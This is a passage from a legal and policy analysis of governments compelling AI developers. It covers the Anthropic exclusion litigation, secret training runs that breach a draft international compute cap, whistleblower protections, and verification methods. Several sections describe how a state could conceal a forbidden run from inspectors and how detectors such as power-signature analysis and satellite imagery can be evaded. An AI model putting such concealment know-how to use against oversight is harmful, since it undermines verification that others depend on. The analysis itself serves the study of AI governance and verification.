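|---|---|---|
| Who creates the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function, or otherwise "subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise "manipulate" it |
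| Need for a hostile motive | Yes | No, according to the majority |
| Was the government punishing speech? | Yes | No, it was reacting to a contract dispute |
| When the company must be heard | Before the designation | Afterwards is enough if the government needs to act quickly |
| Result | Set aside | Upheld |

Katsas reasoned that Anthropic "manipulates" Claude when it trains the model not to perform certain tasks. Anthropic objected that the words around "manipulate", such as "sabotage" and "maliciously", all describe hostile acts. The majority replied that "manipulate" appears twice in the definition and does not always imply bad intent. In its view, section 4713 concerns what a supplier does to a product's function, regardless of motive. The majority accepted that Lin had reasonably found no hostile motive under the other statute.

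Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She applied a common rule that a general phrase at the end of a list takes its meaning from the specific items before it. She concluded that "otherwise manipulate" should cover only deceptive or subversive acts. She warned that the majority's reading would let the government designate any contractor that enforces contract limits officials dislike, even if the limits are lawful and the contractor applies them in good faith.

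Henderson's reading fits the list in section 4713 better than the majority's does. Every supplier decides what its product will and won't do, and if that counts as manipulation, the words "sabotage" and "maliciously" add very little. The majority did have a good reason to read section 4713 more broadly than section 3252, since Congress had replaced "adversary" with "any person" and "subvert" with "manipulate". Under the ruling, according to the law firm's summary, a software company might become a supply-chain risk because it can cut off customers who don't pay.

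The majority's reasoning is also in tension with Lin's finding that the restrictions on military use were purely contractual. Training can make Claude refuse some requests, but the two prohibitions bound the military by contract whether or not the model would have refused. A developer opposing the government in a DPA case could even cite the ruling. If training a restriction into a model alters its design, training it out alters the design again, which supports the argument that a retrained model is a new product.

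On free speech, the two courts drew opposite conclusions from similar facts. The D.C. Circuit concluded that the contract dispute had caused the designation, because the department had tolerated Anthropic's advocacy for years and kept negotiating even after the company published articles calling for limits. Lin pointed out that the department had also accepted the two prohibitions for about two years while praising the company, so the prohibitions alone could not explain the punishment.

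The January memorandum helps to reconcile them. Restrictions that the department had previously accepted now breached its new policy. That explains why the department might remove Claude from its own systems regardless of what Amodei told the newspapers, but not why Hegseth forbade contractors to buy Claude for work unrelated to the military. Lin was reviewing that order and the president's government-wide ban, while the D.C. Circuit was reviewing a narrower measure.

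On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The government opposed the request on November 18. If the court grants the request, more judges than the original three will decide what "manipulate" means.

### What exclusion does to a company that refuses

For now Anthropic has won under one statute and lost under the other, so the section 4713 exclusion remains in force. Military contractors may not use Anthropic's products to perform contracts the exclusion covers. It is less clear whether they may keep Claude in an accounting or personnel system that supports the same work. The National Law Review points out that some may drop Anthropic entirely to avoid the question.

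A company that willfully refuses a valid DPA order commits a crime, whereas an excluded company has broken no law and can keep refusing, but loses customers. Both compulsion and exclusion raise R, the cost of refusing, and exclusion may raise it far more than the DPA's small fine does. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cost it several billion dollars in 2026, including between half and all of its revenue from defense contractors and similar clients. More than a hundred business customers contacted it with worries about the ban.

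The actual damage seems to have been smaller. The D.C. Circuit noted that investors reportedly valued Anthropic at over $900 billion after the exclusion. But Lin had suspended most of the measures within a month, so that valuation is weak evidence of what the full ban would have done. A smaller developer that depended on federal contracts might have gone out of business before the first court hearing.

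The government was excluding Anthropic, but it also used some compulsion to keep the company working during the phase-out. Hegseth declared that Anthropic would keep serving the department for up to six months, and Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was not helpful during that period. Neither named a law that would let the government force a banned supplier to keep working. They never needed one, because Amodei had already offered to help with the transition.

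Excluding a company does not get the government the work it wanted, but it can influence other companies. Lin concluded that officials had wanted to make a public example of Anthropic, and trade associations told her that their members feared similar treatment. Michael's later threat to use export controls gave those companies another reason to worry.

Within hours of the break with Anthropic, its rival OpenAI announced a deal to supply AI to the Pentagon. OpenAI may simply have wanted the contract. But a government that wanted a secret training run would need only one willing developer, and other developers would have seen what happened to the company that refused.

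## Could a compelled company refuse or report a breach of an AI agreement?

A government that can't find a willing developer for a secret training run may order a reluctant one to do it. Suppose the United States and China have joined the agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted, which caps training runs. Each government then orders one of its developers to carry out the forbidden run from the earlier example, twelve days on 10,000 H100s. The American developer receives a classified rated order under the Defense Production Act (DPA). The Chinese developer receives a request from military intelligence, under the National Intelligence Law, for a model that sorts intercepted messages.

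Under the draft agreement, those chips should already be in a monitored facility. To hide the run, the government would have to use chips it never declared, or have the company describe the run as permitted work, such as answering users' questions. A false description would be easier to keep up at a military data center, because the draft gives foreign inspectors less physical access to sites sensitive for national security.

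### One order under two legal systems

| | United States: rated order | China: intelligence request |
|---|---|---|
| Who orders | An agency authorized to place rated orders, such as the Defense Department | State security, police intelligence or military intelligence |
| What officials must find | That the program is necessary or appropriate for national defense | That the help is "necessary"; no written finding |
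| Grounds for refusal | Five optional grounds, which Commerce can remove, and the limits of the act itself | None stated, though officers may not exceed their powers |
| Court review | Federal court, possibly within days | Doubtful, since courts can decline cases about acts of state |
| Penalty | Up to $10,000 and a year in prison; contempt for defying an injunction | Up to 15 days' detention for "obstructing"; up to three years if the consequences are serious |
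| Secrecy | Classification rules or a contract clause | Article 7 and the State Secrets Law |
| Immunity | Section 707, at least against customers whose orders are late | State protection and compensation, but no bar on lawsuits |
| Who may lawfully receive a report | Supervisors, inspectors general, law enforcement and Congress, within the rules on classified information | Unspecified "relevant" Chinese bodies |

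China's legal penalties for refusal are lighter than America's, but an American company is in a much better position to refuse because it can ask a judge who is independent of the president whether the order is lawful. Neither country's law lists the breach of an international agreement as a reason to refuse, or requires an official to consider the agreement before giving the order. The American finding covers a whole program, so the person who signed it may not know about the particular training run.

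Secrecy takes more preparation in the United States. Officials may show a classified order only to people with security clearances, and Anthropic's top-secret facility clearance took 18 months. A secret American order would therefore probably go to a company that already does classified work. Such a company depends more on government contracts than most, and its cleared staff have already signed nondisclosure agreements.

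### When a treaty binds an American court

The American developer would object that the order breaks a promise the United States has made to other countries. The leading case on whether a judge could enforce that promise is *Medellín v. Texas* (2008). José Medellín was a Mexican citizen on death row in Texas, and the police had never told him he could contact his consulate. In 2004 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had broken a treaty on consular relations and must review his case and those of 50 other Mexicans. President George W. Bush told the state courts to comply.

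The Supreme Court ruled six to three that Texas did not have to comply with the international court's decision. Chief Justice John Roberts distinguished self-executing treaties, which courts can apply directly, from treaties that need an act of Congress first. In the United Nations Charter, members "undertake" to comply with the international court's decisions. Roberts read this as a promise that governments would act later, which judges could not enforce. The Court also held that the president could not turn the obligation into domestic law by himself. Texas executed Medellín that August, although the United States was still in breach of international law.

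Most of the draft AI agreement, including the training cap, resembles the promise in *Medellín* because it commits governments to act. Under the article on verifying research bans, for example, governments would pass or amend statutes to create penalties. A court would probably conclude that the developer can't rely on the cap until Congress acts. The whistleblower clause, which makes contracts forbidding protected disclosures "void and unenforceable", reads more like an instruction to a judge. But a court might still not enforce that clause without legislation if the Senate had approved the treaty on the understanding that none of it was self-executing.

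If the treaty were instead self-executing and conflicted with a statute, American courts would apply whichever was later, a rule the Supreme Court stated in *Whitney v. Robertson* (1888). A treaty from 2027 would prevail over the DPA, which dates from 1950. But Congress keeps renewing the DPA, and the government could argue that the next renewal makes the act the later law.

*Cook v. United States* (1933), a Prohibition-era case, suggests that this argument would fail. In 1930 the Coast Guard seized a British ship carrying liquor about eleven and a half miles off Massachusetts. A 1922 statute allowed searches within twelve miles of the coast, but a 1924 treaty with Britain allowed them only within an hour's sailing distance, which was shorter for this slow ship. Congress had re-enacted the statute in the same words in 1930, after the treaty. The Supreme Court held that the treaty still applied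 because Congress had not clearly expressed a wish to override it. A routine renewal of the DPA would resemble that re-enactment, whereas a new clause expressly authorizing training runs above the cap would make Congress's wish to override the agreement clear.

The company would be safest if Congress wrote the cap into a criminal statute, as it did in 1990 for the treaty banning biological weapons. The company could then support a refusal with Baker's point that the DPA's allocation clause doesn't claim to override other laws. The government could answer that the company wouldn't be punished under the criminal statute, because section 707 protects companies from penalties for obeying an order. Congress could prevent this dispute by stating in the new statute that no order under any other act excuses a breach.

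Even without a statute, the developer could cite the old rule that courts read statutes to avoid violating international law where the wording allows. Lawyers disagree about whether the DPA can force a company to take on new work, so a judge could use the agreement to choose the narrower reading. Judges are often reluctant to do this in national security cases, and the government would argue that an agreement without domestic legal force should carry little weight.

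### Suing over an order that nobody may discuss

To use any of these arguments, the American developer has to bring them before a judge. It could file its lawsuit under seal, with lawyers who hold clearances. The government could then invoke the state secrets privilege, which lets it withhold evidence whose disclosure would endanger national security. The Supreme Court set out the modern rule for this privilege in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), after the widows of three civilians killed in a bomber crash asked for the accident report. The Air Force said the report would reveal secret equipment, and the Court accepted this claim without reading the report. The report, which became public decades later, described poor maintenance and contained little that was secret.

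The state secrets privilege can end a contractor's case. In 1991 the Navy canceled the A-12, a stealth attack aircraft, and claimed that General Dynamics and McDonnell Douglas had failed to perform the contract. The companies replied that the government had caused the delays by withholding what it knew about stealth technology. No court could examine that claim without exposing secrets. In 2011 the Supreme Court therefore left both sides where they were when the lawsuit began, so neither could collect from the other.

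That result would be of little use to a developer that sues before starting the run, because the order would still be in place. A company that refuses and waits to be prosecuted might do better. Under the Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980, a judge can dismiss criminal charges if the government won't disclose classified evidence that the defense needs or provide an adequate substitute. Prosecutors might therefore have to choose between dropping the case and revealing the run to a jury.

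This makes the DPA's criminal penalty a weaker threat for secret orders than for open ones, but a chief executive would have to risk prison to test that. Officials could also ask a judge in a closed hearing for an injunction and then seek contempt fines, which is how they overcame Yahoo's resistance in 2008.

The privilege also protects the company from lawsuits by outsiders. Five men sued Jeppesen Dataplan, a Boeing subsidiary, alleging that it had planned the CIA flights that took them to countries where they were tortured. A federal appeals court dismissed their case in 2010, by six votes to five, because litigating it risked exposing state secrets. People harmed by a secretly trained model could lose for the same reason, whether or not section 707 covers their injuries.

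### How the Chinese request would proceed

The Chinese developer might receive its request in a meeting, since Article 14 doesn't require a written order. It could ask for written approval, point out that the run would displace paying customers, or offer a smaller model. Bargaining like this is probably its best chance of avoiding the work, and is less risky than refusing openly.

A Chinese company would have little legal basis in the agreement itself for refusing an order or reporting a breach. China's constitution does not specify whether a treaty outranks an ordinary statute, and courts mostly apply treaties where a statute requires it. The Foreign Relations Law of 2023 commits the state to carrying out its treaties in good faith, but it also bars applying them in ways that harm national sovereignty, security or the public interest. An intelligence officer could cite that restriction to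 argue that national security overrides the training cap.

If the company complained under Article 27 that the officers had exceeded their powers, the run would probably be over before anyone replied. The company would also have to keep the complaint secret, so it could not consult a foreign lawyer or an industry association.

Contacting the agreement's inspectors would be far more dangerous. Article 111 of China's Criminal Law punishes anyone who gives state secrets or intelligence to organizations or people outside the country, usually with five to ten years in prison. In the Log4j case, Alibaba Cloud could lawfully report a flaw to an American foundation because the rules made an exception for the product's supplier. To report to inspectors lawfully, a developer would need a similar exception in both the agreement and the State Secrets Law.

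### Who may receive a protected report

California's Senate Bill 53 has been in force since January 1, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Act on frontier artificial intelligence models and whistleblower protections*. It protects some employees of frontier developers, but not contractors, when they report a "catastrophic risk". The risk must be that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that the law protects only "covered employees", those responsible for dealing with critical safety incidents, and that nobody knows yet how broadly courts will read the term.

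Exceeding a computing cap would not meet that test by itself. An engineer would need reason to believe that the model could, for example, escape its developer's control or help someone make a biological weapon. The run may not need to reach California's threshold for a frontier model, which is more than 10^26 operations, twenty times the forbidden run. The definition of catastrophic risk for employees' reports, as LawAI quotes it, covers any "foundation model" that a frontier developer builds.

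A bigger obstacle is that the statute excludes risks from "lawful activity of the federal government", according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Whether the secret run is lawful depends on the same questions a court would face in the developer's own lawsuit. If the agreement has no domestic force and the DPA authorizes the order, the run is lawful and the engineer's report may lose its protection. If Congress has enacted the cap into law, any employee could report the run under California's older whistleblower law, which covers violations of federal law.

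An employee can send the report to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with power to investigate. State officials may then pass it to the legislature, the governor, state agencies or the federal government, which gave the order in this example. The law does not explicitly protect public disclosure, even in an emergency. An employer that retaliates faces a state fine of at most $10,000, though the employee can also sue for damages.

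The proposed federal law, the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, is broader in most respects. It would cover contractors and former employees, and protect reports of any substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. An employee who suffered retaliation could get the job back with double back pay, and take the case to a jury if the Labor Department didn't decide it within 180 days. No contract could waive these rights.

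Under the bill, employees could report to regulators, law enforcement, the attorney general, any member of Congress, or people within the company, but it names no foreign or international body. It protects only "lawful" acts, so it would not excuse an employee who broke secrecy law. It also treats weak security that might let foreigners acquire advanced AI as a danger to report, so it is an unlikely basis for telling foreign inspectors about a secret model.

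The bill was introduced on May 15, 2025 and was still in committee in July 2026, according to PolicySoup's *S. 1792 (119th) Congressional Activities*. It does not appear to have passed since, and it will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027 unless it passes before then. Twenty-two groups have urged the Senate Judiciary Committee's chairman to support it, according to the committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*.

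Neither law protects someone who reports a breach to the other party's inspectors. If the work is classified, the report could be a serious crime. Section 794 of title 18 of the US Code provides for up to life in prison, and in some cases death, for giving a foreign government national defense information with reason to believe it will benefit that government. The draft agreement would protect people who in good faith inform "the coalition or a Party", along with their families and close associates. But American and Chinese legislators would have to write matching exceptions into their secrecy laws before an engineer could rely on that protection.

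The engineer might eventually get word of the forbidden run to other governments lawfully, through Congress. In 1971 Senator Mike Gravel read parts of the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, into the record of a Senate subcommittee, and the Supreme Court held the next year that the Constitution protected him from prosecution for it. A member who learned of the run could announce it in the same way. But the engineer would first have to find a member whom the secrecy rules allowed him to tell, and that member would have to be willing to expose the government's breach.

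The draft agreement protects only individuals, so a company that reported a breach in its own name would have no protection. Some companies have tried to signal that they received a secret demand by no longer stating that they had received none. Reddit stated in its transparency report for 2014 that it had never received a national security letter or a foreign intelligence order. It left the statement out of the next report, which readers could take as a sign that it had since received one. An AI agreement could require executives to certify every month that nobody had ordered them to break it. A missing certificate would not prove a breach, but it could justify an inspection. No American court appears to have decided whether the government can force a company to keep publishing a statement that has become false.

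### Biopreparat

The Soviet Union ran a much larger secret program in breach of a treaty. It signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and set up Biopreparat a year later. Officially, Biopreparat was a civilian organization that made vaccines and other medical products, and it did make some. But military officers held senior posts, and the defense ministry paid for the weapons work. By most accounts, Biopreparat employed more than 30,000 people at its peak. Managers gave many of them cover stories and told them only what their tasks required.

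Other governments had suspicions. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. But no senior insider told the West about Biopreparat until October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain during a trip to Paris. When British and American officials visited four sites in January 1991, their hosts evaded questions and denied any weapons work. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy director, left for the United States in 1992, the year President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the program.

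Biopreparat therefore stayed hidden for about sixteen years in spite of its enormous staff. If N people know about a violation and each has a probability q of reporting it, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − q)^N.

If 200 people know and q is 1 percent, the formula gives 87 percent. If q is instead 0.1 percent, or if only 20 people know, the result falls to 18 percent. The formula assumes that people decide independently, but fear and loyalty affect everyone at once, so even the lower figure may be too high. A state can also choose people for whom q is close to zero and keep the others ignorant, as the Soviet managers did.

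The comparison is imperfect. The biological weapons treaty had no inspectors, no reporting channel and no promise of asylum, and most Soviet scientists could not travel. Staff covered by the draft AI agreement would have more ways to report, but they might have only weeks to do so before the model was finished. Biopreparat was also state-owned. It had no private shareholders to protect and no independent lawyers who might have challenged an order, so its record doesn't show how a private company with customers abroad would have behaved.

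### Checks that do not depend on the company

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* assumes that chip designers, manufacturers, cloud companies and users may all collude in a government effort. That assumption is right for a compelled company, because its staff may have to deceive inspectors even if they don't want to. Most of the checks in the 2025 and 2026 proposals still need someone's cooperation.

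| Check | Whose cooperation it needs | Value against the forbidden run |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors, cameras and sensors at the data center | The company and its government | High for declared chips, none for undeclared ones |
| Interviews and whistleblower offices | The government, to let staff attend | Depends on whether the people who know are sent |
| Electricity records | The utility | Moderate; many factories and data centers use as much power |
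| Satellite images | Nobody | Uncertain at 10,000 H100s, especially if the site is disguised |
| Intelligence on purchases, finances and staff | Nobody | Better for a new cluster than for chips the company already has |

If the run takes place on declared chips, its power use may reveal it. Training repeats the same cycle of computation thousands of times, producing a rhythm in the data center's electricity use. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) describes a detector for this rhythm. In long runs, it caught most attempts at concealment within a day. With the best method of concealment, about one run in seven was still undetected after a day, but producing an equally good model took 93 percent more computation. The twelve-day run would then take about 23 days, giving the detector more time to catch it. Someone still has to supply genuine power readings, and a government that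 controls the meters could falsify them.

Satellites can be used to look for data centers without a company's permission. Koopmanschap and Barten report that a program trained to recognize data centers in satellite images found every one above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size. A 10-megawatt data center typically has cooling towers that look out of place on such a small building. The forbidden run would use almost exactly 10 megawatts, so it is at the limit of what the method can detect. The result comes from a single analysis of sites that nobody was trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that even sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s could escape notice if they were deliberately concealed.

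*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 checks and separates those aimed at covert projects from those for declared organizations and chips. Tracking spending looks like a promising way to find covert projects. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) estimates that secretly developing a model as large as Meta's Llama 3.1-405B under the draft agreement's limits would cost about $441 million, mostly for equipment, buildings and staff. Purchases on that scale leave records with banks and suppliers, but undeclared chips that the developer already owned would not appear in new purchases. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* says that no single method defeats a determined state, so it relies on combining several.

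Two papers propose ways for employees to report a breach despite the host government's control. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that the government regularly send relevant employees to a building secured by the inspectors. Every visit would last the same length of time, so nobody could tell who had reported something. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes that international inspectors interview employees in neutral places, and estimates that these interviews could be ready within a year. The government could leave out the engineers who worked on a secret training run, or send others in their place. Inspectors could check the visitors against published papers and staff lists, and treat a refusal to send someone as a sign of a breach.

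If a report gets through, the draft requires the host country to open the suspected site within 24 hours after the executive council approves an inspection, so inspectors could arrive while a twelve-day run was still under way. But the government that ordered the run could veto the inspection in the council. A veto would at least reveal that the government had something to protect, and other governments could respond outside the agreement.

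### How much deterrence survives an order

Compulsion does not remove every corporate deterrent when the order is open, so a compelled company may still have reason to resist. Once a government announces the order, customers, staff and foreign governments all know about it. In the terms used earlier, p is 1, and a company that cares only about money will comply only if G + R > C. For a developer with many foreign customers, C could exceed G + R.

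Staff can also resist an open order together. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract. A company under a rated order would not be free to make that choice, but its engineers could still resign.

A lawsuit may be too slow to stop the run, since Anthropic waited seventeen days for its first court suspension in March 2026. A company can refuse to start the run while it waits, but it risks prosecution. In China, a company given an open order could not bring a comparable lawsuit, and it could still lose business abroad, as Huawei did.

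Foreign courts may excuse a compelled company more readily than its customers would. American buyers sued Chinese vitamin C makers for fixing prices and won a judgment of about $147 million. The companies argued that China's government had required them to coordinate, and the Chinese commerce ministry supported them. After a long dispute over how much weight to give the ministry's account, a federal appeals court ordered the case dismissed in 2021 out of respect for Chinese law. A compelled AI developer could try the same defense abroad. The defense would be less persuasive to a government that saw the forbidden model as a threat to its security, and that government could seize the company's assets or block its products without waiting for a court.

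Secret orders leave a company much less room to resist, because customers hear nothing, the company has to sue in secret, and an engineer who resigns can't explain why. Outsiders might still notice resignations, because the draft agreement lets its technical body track where researchers with relevant experience work. Several sudden departures from one team could attract attention, though people in this industry often change jobs.

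Leaks remain possible but usually come late. Mark Klein, a technician at AT&T, learned in 2003 of a locked room in San Francisco where equipment copied internet traffic for the National Security Agency. He gave documents about it to a civil liberties group in January 2006, after he had retired and newspapers had reported on the wider program. His evidence supported a lawsuit against AT&T, but Congress later gave the company immunity. A company deciding today whether to obey a secret order would have to weigh uncertain losses from exposure years later against contempt fines that officials could threaten that same week.
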